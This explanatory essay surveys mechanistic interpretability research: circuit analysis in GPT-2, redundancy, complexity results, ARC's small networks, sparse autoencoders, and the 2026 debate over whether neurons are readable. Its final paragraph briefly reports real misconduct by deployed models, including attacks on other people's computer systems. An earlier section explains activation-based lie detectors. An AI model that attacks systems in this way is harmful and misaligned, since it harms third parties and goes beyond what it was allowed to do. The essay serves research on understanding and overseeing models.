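If both changes are small, the interaction is therefore much smaller. For example, suppose the output is the square of the total, and the total is 1 on the corrupted prompt. If the component and the rest each add 1 on the clean prompt, the restoring effect is 3 and the removal effect is 5, so the interaction is 2. If each adds only 0.1, the effects are 0.21 and 0.23, so the interaction is 0.02. Making the changes a tenth as large makes the interaction a hundredth as large.

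This helps explain why interactions were easy to overlook. An influential 2020 study of gender bias found that the two effects were nearly equal in one of its datasets, and so assumed there were no interactions. The prompts in that dataset differed only in a pronoun, "she" or "he", so the values inside the model hardly changed.

Interactions are also scarce in some of the networks that researchers use to check their methods. A tool called Tracr converts a human-written program into a transformer, so researchers know the correct explanation in advance. It gives each of the program's variables its own space in the running total, and most effects add. In 99 of 129 such networks, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component on any pair of inputs. A method that does well on these networks can still fail on an ordinary language model.

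### How much the rankings disagree

Researchers usually care more about which components score highest than about their exact scores. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each of the two effects and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a verb to a singular or plural noun | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
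| Picking the right name, with the two names swapped in the corrupted prompt | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Completing a year so that it is later than an earlier one | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Picking the right name, with unrelated names in the corrupted prompt | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Picking the right name, with unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

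The rankings agree best when the clean and corrupted prompts are most alike. In the last two rows, a head's removal effect is almost useless for predicting its restoring effect.

Very similar prompts can hide important components. When the corrupted prompt only swaps Ann and Tom, one name still appears twice, so heads that detect the repetition do nearly the same thing on both prompts, and patching them changes little. GPT-2 small's four known induction heads help with this detection, yet all four fall outside the top 26 in the removal ranking when the names are swapped. When the corrupted prompt uses unrelated names instead, one of the four ranks second.

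### The circuit that picks the right name

The name task is a good test because Kevin Wang and colleagues had already mapped its circuit in GPT-2 small by hand, and had removed heads both singly and in groups. They identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Nine detect a repeated name and its position. Four others use that information to keep the model from predicting the repeated name. "Name movers" then copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also includes eight backup heads and two "negative name movers", which push the output towards the wrong answer.

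Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The strongest name mover has the largest restoring effect of any head, 2.58. Its removal effect is only 0.29, which ranks 12th, because the rest of the model makes up for most of the loss. Four of the backup heads, which behave much like name movers, rank between 4th and 12th by restoring effect but between 15th and 128th by removal effect.

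Ranking by the restoring effect misses other heads. All nine heads that detect the repetition are in the top 26 by removal effect. Only one is in the top 26 by restoring effect, ranking 19th with a score of 0.02. If a researcher restores one of these heads while the model is processing unrelated names, the name movers still have neither Ann nor Tom to copy.

Knowing both scores for every head would still not be enough to predict the effect of removing several together. Replacing the circuit's 26 heads with their corrupted values lowers the score difference between the names by 4.75. Replacing all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68, and does less damage than replacing the 26 on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

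This happens because the effect of the other 118 heads depends on whether the circuit is working. When it is, replacing them lowers the difference by 1.44, so they are helping. When the circuit is already gone, replacing them raises the difference by about 1.08, so they were pushing the model towards the wrong name.

The heads called "backups" also behave differently from one another. Removing all the name movers raises the effect of removing one backup head from 0.05 to 0.31, and another backup goes from hurting the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. But three of the four backups most like name movers barely change, so their low removal scores must come from interactions with something else. The largest such change the paper reports is in a negative name mover, which goes from hurting the task by 1.25 to helping it by 0.27. Much of the compensation seems to come from a head that stops hurting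 the task, which is not what people usually mean by a backup.

### Redundancy in a model of cells

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, reports much more uniform results in Geneformer, a transformer-based foundation model of cells. The components were features, patterns of activity that a second network had learned to pick out. Kendiukhov switched off each of 4,065 features in one layer and found 1,393,850 detectable effects on features in three later layers. Eight of the 20 features with the most effects matched no known biological pathway, so a researcher who studied only the recognisable features would have missed them.

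Kendiukhov then removed features in groups. Removing two from the same pathway had, on average, 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and removing three had 0.59 times the sum. If removing each feature alone had an effect of 1, removing two would have an effect of about 1.5, and removing three about 1.8. Of 5,000 measured effects of removing three features, 94.1 per cent were smaller than the sum, 5.8 per cent were about equal to it, and seven were larger.

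Kendiukhov interprets this as massive redundancy and concludes that the model has no logical gates that need several features at once. The data do not support that conclusion, because such a gate would also make the joint effect smaller than the sum. In the three-key lock, removing any one key lowers the output by 1, and so does removing all three, so the joint effect is one third of the sum. With backups like the two pumps, the joint effect is instead larger than the sum.

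GPT-2's name circuit has a real example of components working in series. Nine heads detect the repetition and four others use that information, which makes 36 pairs. In every pair, removing both heads does less damage than the sum of removing each alone, because breaking a chain twice is little worse than breaking it once. The Geneformer results could come from chains like this, from gates, or from later features whose activity cannot fall below zero. They suggest that backups like the two pumps are rare among the features tested.

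Kendiukhov tested a small and unusual sample of only eight groups of three features, and seven of the groups each came from a single pathway. The one group that mixed two pathways produced four of the seven effects that were larger than the sum. The sample is too small to establish anything, but this result makes mixed groups the obvious ones to test next.

### Does training keep unrelated circuits apart?

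In theory, training should limit most interactions between components. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that uses the same layer to recall which city the Eiffel Tower is in and to do arithmetic with the months of the year. If the circuits for these two tasks interfered, the network would sometimes give wrong answers, which training penalises. Unrelated circuits should therefore hardly interact, and the network should contain small blocks of strongly interacting parts, much like Simon's nearly decomposable systems.

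This is consistent with the results from the name circuit, whose heads all work on the same task, but it leaves some interactions unexplained. Training penalises interference only on the inputs it uses, and it doesn't directly penalise strange behaviour that appears when someone removes half the heads.

Bushnaq and colleagues also developed a way to look for parts that are separable in this sense. They split each weight matrix of a small language model (67 million parameters) into many simple pieces that add up to almost exactly the original. They train a second network to predict which pieces matter for each input. It must be possible to remove the other pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.

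The phrase "in any combination" is needed because two pieces might cancel each other out. Removing both would then do no harm, but removing only one would, so both have to count as important. The same condition lets researchers combine explanations. The pieces that matter for one sentence, together with those that matter for another, should still give the right output for both.

The method ended up using about 10,000 pieces, of which about 205 matter for each word on average. When the researchers partly removed the others at random, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, about the same as the original model's loss after 27 per cent of its training. This result is promising but well short of a faithful copy.

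They also used an optimiser to search for the most damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces. On a standard scale where identical predictions score 0, the altered model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.8 after 20 steps of the search and by 40 after 320. So harmful combinations exist, although random removals rarely find them. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete resistance to such a search might not be desirable, since the search can exploit tiny amounts of noise in parts that do almost nothing in normal use. They say they don't know how much resistance is enough.

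Their direct evidence for limited interaction is preliminary. They estimated how often two pieces make large contributions to the same neurons at the same time. Most pairs overlapped little, and much of the remaining overlap was within groups of related pieces or involved a few pieces that overlapped with almost all the others. One of the four layers had noticeably more overlap than the others. The estimate also doesn't measure whether the overlap affects the model's output, so it supports the theoretical argument only weakly.

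### Several explanations for one network

Even perfect measurements might lead to more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check nearly exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

A network could calculate this in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is true but not both. It could also check for "A without B" and for "B without A", and answer yes if it finds either. The output is the same but the intermediate steps are different, so it seems that looking inside the network should show which method it uses.

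Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, or parts of the network that could each do the whole task alone. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logical operation consistent with its activity. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, about 45,500 in total, and most of these were incompatible with one another.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate methods and looking for places in the network that might carry out each step. To test a match, they replaced a step's value with its value from another input and checked that the network's output changed as the method predicted. Both methods passed perfectly, in 159 different arrangements. In the lobster neurons, different circuits could produce the same behaviour, whereas here a single network fits many explanations even though every weight is known.

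The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. A large language model has far more neurons than these networks and performs far more tasks, so it is hard to guess whether it would have more interpretations or fewer. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toy models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at larger scales should show why.

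An analysis can also produce an explanation when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal values could partly distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones, although the model had learned nothing. The values still contained information about the words in the reviews, but that doesn't mean the model was using this information to judge them.

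Random networks are easy to make, so a researcher can apply the same method to 20 of them and check whether the trained network's score beats all of theirs. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, this would happen only one time in 21.

This test does not help to choose between explanations that all fit a trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of this problem. Sometimes the evidence is too thin because a researcher has only recorded the network's activity, and stricter limits on what counts as an explanation can help. At other times the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour. Researchers then need more varied interventions, such as swapping the values of particular steps instead of just removing components. Asking fewer questions cannot help, because any explanation that answers all the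 questions correctly also answers a smaller set of them.

One can also argue that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Classical mechanics is useful even though physicists have two different formulations of it that make identical predictions. Similarly, an engineer who wants to correct a model's mistakes may be content with any explanation that leads to the right correction. This argument is good when someone can check the result. It is weaker when people want to use an explanation to predict what a model will do in a situation they can't test, because explanations that agree on all the tests so far may disagree there.

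### How hard is it to find a circuit?

There are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 heads from 144, too many to try. The search would still be easy if the effects of the heads added up, because a researcher could measure each head separately and take the best 26.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) shows how much difference it makes whether effects add up, though for inputs instead of components. The problem is to decide whether fixing a small number of a network's inputs guarantees its output. In a single-layer network, each input adds a fixed amount to the total, so checking the most influential inputs is enough. With more layers, the problem is among the hardest in a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Even checking one proposed set of inputs means considering every possible combination of values for the rest.

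*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) extends this kind of analysis to circuits. It proves that many versions of the search for circuits are NP-hard or worse. Several remain hard even when the network has few layers or an approximate answer is enough. As with spin glasses, P might equal NP, and trained networks may be much easier than the worst case. The proofs cover only simple layered networks.

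A weaker goal is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, one that works and has at least one indispensable component. Adolfi and colleagues show that this is easy. A researcher can list the components in any order and remove them from the top. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing one more component must break it. Repeatedly halving the search range can find such a point among a million components in about 20 tests. The components left just before the break form the circuit. Many of them may do nothing, and a different order may give a different circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also covers automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

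### Using interactions as a diagnostic

Vaidvanathan and colleagues don't think researchers should try to get rid of interactions. Describing them completely would require testing every combination of components, but measuring each component's interaction with the rest of the model takes far fewer runs. For 144 heads, this measurement takes 290 runs for each pair of prompts: one clean, one corrupted, and two for each head. Ordinary patching in one direction takes about half as many, while testing every pair of heads would add another 10,296.

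If a component's interaction is close to zero, its score is about the same whether the rest of the model is processing the clean or the corrupted prompt. In the name circuit, the sign of the interaction was also a clue to what a head does. Most name movers and the backups that resemble them had negative interactions, while the heads that detect repetition had positive interactions and almost no restoring effect. A researcher could use these patterns to decide which groups of heads to remove together.

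A positive interaction can be an ambiguous clue, though. The negative name movers also have positive interactions, but they relate to the rest of the circuit differently. Removing one of the heads that suppress the repeated name makes a repetition detector matter less, and it also halves the harm done by both negative name movers. Telling these cases apart required testing pairs of heads. The name circuit was also an unusually easy case, because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what its heads do and the heads fall into distinct groups. In a circuit that nobody has mapped, or one whose heads each have many roles, a researcher who found a large interaction would know that the single scores can't be trusted, but perhaps not what to replace them with.

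## Can very large neural networks be explained from their parts?

The circuit that picks the right name does one narrow task in GPT-2 small, which has just over 100 million parameters. The largest language models now have trillions. Some critics think further mapping will never explain a model that large, because it is the wrong kind of system to explain from its parts. Other researchers reported in late 2026 that the parts are much easier to read than most of the field had believed.

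### Complexity, compression and edge cases

Dan Hendrycks, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, and Laura Hiscott argue against it in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe large networks as complex systems, with many weak, nonlinear connections between huge numbers of components. They think AI researchers should start with higher-level properties, just as meteorologists do not follow every molecule of air and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. This objection to methodological reduction leaves open whether someone could later explain the higher-level properties from the components, as Weinberg thought physics does for cold fronts.

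Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so a one-paragraph explanation would be more than a billion times smaller than the model. If it captured the model's behaviour, they argue, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same job. Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem ages ago.

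This is a good argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but few sciences explain anything large that briefly. A physiology textbook can run to a million words, and a doctor treating a kidney doesn't need the chapter on the ear. A single decision may also have a short explanation even if the whole model doesn't. For example, no simple rule distinguishes pedestrians from everything else, but a self-driving car might have missed a particular pedestrian because a bicycle hid her legs.

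A network might also have levels that people can study separately. An engineer calculating whether a bridge will stand uses the stiffness of the steel and ignores its crystals. If language models are like this, a sentence might involve thousands of small operations but only a handful of high-level ones, and someone checking for deception would need to follow only those. Nobody has shown that large models have such levels, so this argument shows only that size alone doesn't make explanation hopeless.

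A short explanation also leaves out exceptions. A rule that correctly predicts a model's answer in 999 cases out of 1,000 will be wrong about a thousand times in a million uses, and those may be the cases that do harm. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule covers. This is their most serious objection, but it applies at least as much to the higher-level descriptions they prefer, which leave out even more detail.

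Hendrycks and Hiscott also list past disappointments. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision, barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. One neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a particular kind of sentence, but when researchers tried a different collection of texts, it responded most strongly to other kinds. Google DeepMind spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

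In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (2025) answers skeptics with examples of studies of networks' internals that led to better networks, including improved image-recognition models. He also argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still try to explain, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This comparison is only partly fair, since nobody designed the weights.

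Potts concedes more on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing in the near term, while investing in interpretability for when such tests start to fail.

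### If the quickest way to predict a model is to run it

Another argument against mechanistic interpretability rests on computational irreducibility, which means that no method can predict a system's behaviour faster than simulating every step. Ecosystems, brains and advanced AI systems acting in the world may all be irreducible. If an AI system is, studying its weights cannot show what it will do any faster than running it in the world. Coarse-grained models could still make reliable predictions, but only about a few broad features of its behaviour.

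Nobody has proved that a trained language model is irreducible, and Israeli and Goldenfeld showed with cellular automata that even irreducible systems can have predictable aspects. Each run of a model gives the output for only one input. Someone who wants to know how often a model gives dangerous advice across a trillion possible prompts cannot try them all, so even an imperfect way of deriving the answer from the weights could be useful. Turing's theorem rules out a method that answers such questions for every program, but programmers often prove things about particular programs.

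The argument is stronger when it is applied to the model and its surroundings together. A model's weights do not determine which users, websites and other programs it will interact with, so an analyst who understood every weight could predict what the model would do in a given situation, but not which situations would arise.

### What would count as fully understanding a network?

The objections about size do not apply to a network with ten parameters. The Alignment Research Center offers *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as a test for anyone who hopes to understand large models completely. In one family, the network reads a sequence of numbers one at a time and must give the position of the second-largest. For 3, 9, 7, the answer is the third position.

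The Alignment Research Center (ARC) counts something as an explanation of a very large neural network if it gives a mechanistic estimate of the network's performance, meaning one that deduces accuracy from the weights instead of testing the network on examples. A very crude mechanistic estimate is that a network choosing between ten positions will be right 10 per cent of the time. One way ARC judges better estimates is to compare their errors with those of random sampling that uses the same amount of computing.

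The other, surprise accounting, defines full understanding. It counts one bit for each yes-or-no fact about the weights that must be checked for the explanation and that could as easily have gone the other way. It adds more bits if the network's true accuracy is still surprising given the explanation. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it. For example, picking the best of about a thousand random networks takes ten bits. If the total is much higher than the number of bits used in training, the explanation must be treating some facts that have a common cause as separate coincidences.

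### Ten parameters, 32 and 432

ARC's smallest example has ten parameters, two neurons and a sequence of two numbers, so the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. The researchers worked out how the trained network does this and then built a perfect version by hand. If the numbers are x and then y, the two neurons in the perfect version hold

after the first number: max(0, x) and max(0, −x)

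after the second number: max(0, y − x) and max(0, x − y)

The score for the first position is the first neuron's value minus the second's, and the score for the second position is the reverse. For the inputs 3 and 5, the neurons end at 2 and 0, so the positions score 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the 3.

The trained network's weights have the same signs but slightly different sizes. The difference between its two scores is a₀x − a₁y, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in each of six regions of possible inputs. In four of these regions, one of x and y is always larger than the other, and it is enough to check which of a₀ and a₁ is larger. The line x = y runs through the other two regions, so a₀ and a₁ have to be almost equal there, and they match to within about one part in 2,048. The network therefore goes wrong only when x and y are almost equal. ARC calculates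 that this happens about once in 13,000 tries, which is very close to the measured rate.

This took a few calculations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of examples to be as accurate. The surprise comes to 40 bits: 14 for checking the signs and some of the sizes of the weights, 4 for the four easy regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the optimisation that training needed, and so considers the network fully understood.

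The next network has 32 parameters and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Its four neurons process three numbers in turn. Each neuron is either zero or positive after each number, so there are up to 2¹² = 4,096 patterns of zero and positive values. ARC used approximate symmetries between the neurons to avoid checking every pattern. Its estimate was about as efficient as sampling, and ARC says it "more-or-less" understands the network.

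This approach fails for the network with 432 parameters, which has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. It has up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns (about 10⁴⁸), though many of them could never occur. ARC's researchers instead looked for neurons with recognisable functions. One tracks the largest number before the latest one, and another records how far the latest number exceeds it. Three more help calculate the largest number that remains when one is left out, relative to the latest number. This is useful for finding the second-largest number. In the sequence 3, 9, 7, leaving out the 3 or the 7 still gives a largest number of 9, but leaving out the 9 gives 7, which is the second-largest.

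With this idea, the researchers built a 22-neuron network by hand that was right 99 per cent of the time. But they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the hand-built one. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and the small errors in each approximate description add up. Testing the network on a thousand random sequences measures its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. ARC could not produce a competitive estimate from its partial understanding, and offered the problem as an open challenge.

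Some readers have taken up the challenge. One found that a simple formula closely describes four of the neurons, using the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that switching off almost any neuron greatly reduces the network's accuracy, so an explanation can ignore few of them. Neither had derived the accuracy from the network's weights, as the challenge requires.

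ARC has moved towards methods that no person would need to follow. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes a conjecture that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable advice about the network. It reports progress on random-weight networks and trained two-layer networks. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, hopes to produce the advice by detecting structure as training adds it to a model. A million random trials would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a billion uses, so the aim is to estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically without having to see it fail.

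Such an estimate could be as long and complicated as the model, so the argument about compression does not apply to it. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability. The approach is far from working on language models, since ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to match random sampling on the 432-parameter network.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

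Researchers who study large models usually take on the easier task of finding out what each component represents. For several years, their main obstacle seemed to be polysemantic neurons, which respond to apparently unrelated things. The most famous one, in the image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading them over shared neurons. Two neurons can hold three concepts, for example, if each concept produces its own pattern of activity:

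| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

You can check for a concept by multiplying each neuron's activity by that concept's number in the table and adding the results. If only A is present, the check gives 1 for A and −0.5 for the other two, and later layers can treat negative results as zero. If A and B are both present, their patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the check gives 0.5 for each of them and −1 for C. If all three are present, the patterns cancel and every check gives 0. The scheme therefore works if the concepts rarely occur together, but someone who looked only at neuron 1 would find that all three affect it.

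If networks are like this, neurons are the wrong parts to study. A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to look for better ones. It converts the model's activity into the activity of a much larger set of units, then uses those units to approximate the original activity. Training penalises poor approximations and the use of many units at once. Ideally, each unit represents one concept.

Sparse autoencoders rebuild a network's activity only approximately, and the errors can matter a great deal. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing. Google DeepMind gave the method lower priority in March 2025. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that sparse autoencoders had done worse than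 a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, sparse autoencoders and several other methods can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

### Are the neurons readable after all?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped find the early evidence for superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread it, though he presents this as a working hypothesis. He went back to InceptionV1, where one circuit had seemed to store information about cars in unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. He thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape that both have, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may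 be easier to understand* (2026).

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to network design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were in the new version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things.

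Cammarata reports preliminary estimates from Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. He counted positive and negative activity separately, because a neuron can do a different job in each direction. About 90 per cent of these halves had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. In a project he had started in 2023, only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. He warns that the new percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts and what one considers a single job.

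He attributes most of the remaining oddities to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think these patterns were unrelated. But a clever observer can find a link between almost any two things after the fact, so this theory needs tests of whether a neuron's description predicts activity that wasn't used to write the description.

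Cammarata's colleagues at the start-up Goodfire ran tests of this kind on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026). The model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many groups of neurons and a router sends each token to a few of them. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activity in the groups the router chose, the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. They then traced which neurons drive each neuron and which ones use its output, and found that most neurons have a single role or one that matters far more than the rest.

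AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways. A second model used them to judge whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and it was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternatives were random text. When the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activity with what the description predicted, they repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. A model could use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons really are polysemantic.

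*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a separate study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both in a question about a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs have little in common, and an automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention John, but its effect on the output is simple. In the cases sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

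They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable.

### How many neurons does one prediction need?

In the earlier scaling-law example, where a model has a loss of 2.0, a 2.9 per cent rise in loss would be about as harmful as cutting the number of parameters to a fifth. By that standard, the activity that Tigges and colleagues removed matters in combination, although each piece of it is weak.

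Reading most neurons one at a time also leaves a great deal to read. A pseudonymous group, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. These are the results for four families of ordinary models, without separate experts:

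| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Describing the 286,000 neurons behind a single token in the largest Gemma model, at ten words each, would take almost three million words. But many questions can be answered with far fewer neurons. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both small and faithful to the model.

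The group also found that Goodfire's figure leaves out neurons that are always on. Including them raises the share of active neurons that the model keeps under Goodfire's rule from 8 per cent to about 18 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same neurons. inneratom-ai has not yet checked whether this also holds for the model Goodfire tested.

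Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. The models Goodfire tested are public, so others can repeat its measurements. Shone and Dunlap's results, from outside the company, support part of its case.

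### Labelling neurons and predicting the whole

Other interpretability researchers reacted to Cammarata's essay more cautiously than much of the public did. MIT Technology Review quoted three of them in October, according to the same summary of its reporting. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Potts called it little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. The November studies came after these comments, and they address Potts's objection that the essay is a hunch better than they address Hilton's objections. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

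Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent are compatible because they measure different things. Someone can know what most neurons represent and still be unable to derive what the network will do. ARC's researchers had clear descriptions of five neurons in the 432-parameter network, and a reader described four quite closely, but no one could calculate the network's accuracy from those descriptions.

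Small errors in the descriptions can also add up. Suppose a model chooses between two words by adding 10,000 contributions, of which 5,050 are +1 and 4,950 are −1. The total is 100, so it picks the first word. If every description is wrong by 0.01 in a random direction, the predicted total will typically be off by only 1. But if every description is too low by 0.01, the predicted total is 0, and the descriptions no longer predict the choice even though each is 99 per cent accurate. Interactions between components would add further errors.

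A high score on a test of neuron descriptions can also overstate how good the descriptions are. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in a thousand, and a judge uses its description to predict which passages those are. The judge is right 95 per cent of the time, both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. In ordinary text, about 50 of every 51 passages the judge picks out will be false alarms.

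In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that researchers originally hoped mechanistic interpretability would help them anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had yet seen. But a description based on one collection of texts may not hold for very different ones, as happened with the BERT neuron. Tigges and colleagues found that descriptions can be used to write new text that strongly activates a neuron. This is some evidence against the worry, but it shows only that a description covers one kind of text that activates the neuron, not every kind.

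### Representations instead of neurons

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down with representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons. In a simple version, a researcher records a model's activity while it answers honestly and while it lies, averages each set, and subtracts the lying average from the honest one. If two neurons average (3, 1) during honest answers and (1, 2) during lies, the difference is (2, −1). Multiplying each neuron's activity by its number in the difference and adding the results gives 5 for typical honest answers and 0 for typical lies, which makes a simple lie detector. Adding (2, −1) to the model's activity while it lies pushes it towards the honest pattern.

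They report using such methods to make models more honest, harder to attack and ignorant of dangerous subjects. They also note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers, and infer that single components reveal little compared with how the components are organised. Redundancy would explain this behaviour just as well, since the remaining layers may do the same work as the removed ones.

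These methods don't require explaining individual neurons, but researchers have to choose what to look for and collect good examples. If the honest answers in the experiment were also more confident than the lies, the researcher may have built a detector of confidence. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe a technique that depends less on such choices. It identifies the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at each point, whether or not it does so. They find that models use a small set of these representations for flexible reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. If so, training has produced a coarse-grained description that researchers can read, although it leaves out most of what happens inside the model.

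Neurons and representations are also less distinct than the debate suggests. In most language models, a neuron outside the attention heads adds one fixed pattern, multiplied by the neuron's activity, to the running total, so its output is a direction like (2, −1). Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that steering models with the patterns of single neurons worked about as well as steering them with patterns found by training.

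### Pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has largely stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress by experiment (Nanda et al., *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, December 2025). It can then use whatever method works, whether or not it adds to a complete account of the network.

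Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how models work, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Another is that the company has had to investigate real cases of misconduct by its models, including attacks on other people's computer systems. Anthropic has published investigations of several such incidents, a use of interpretability that Potts could not cite in 2025.

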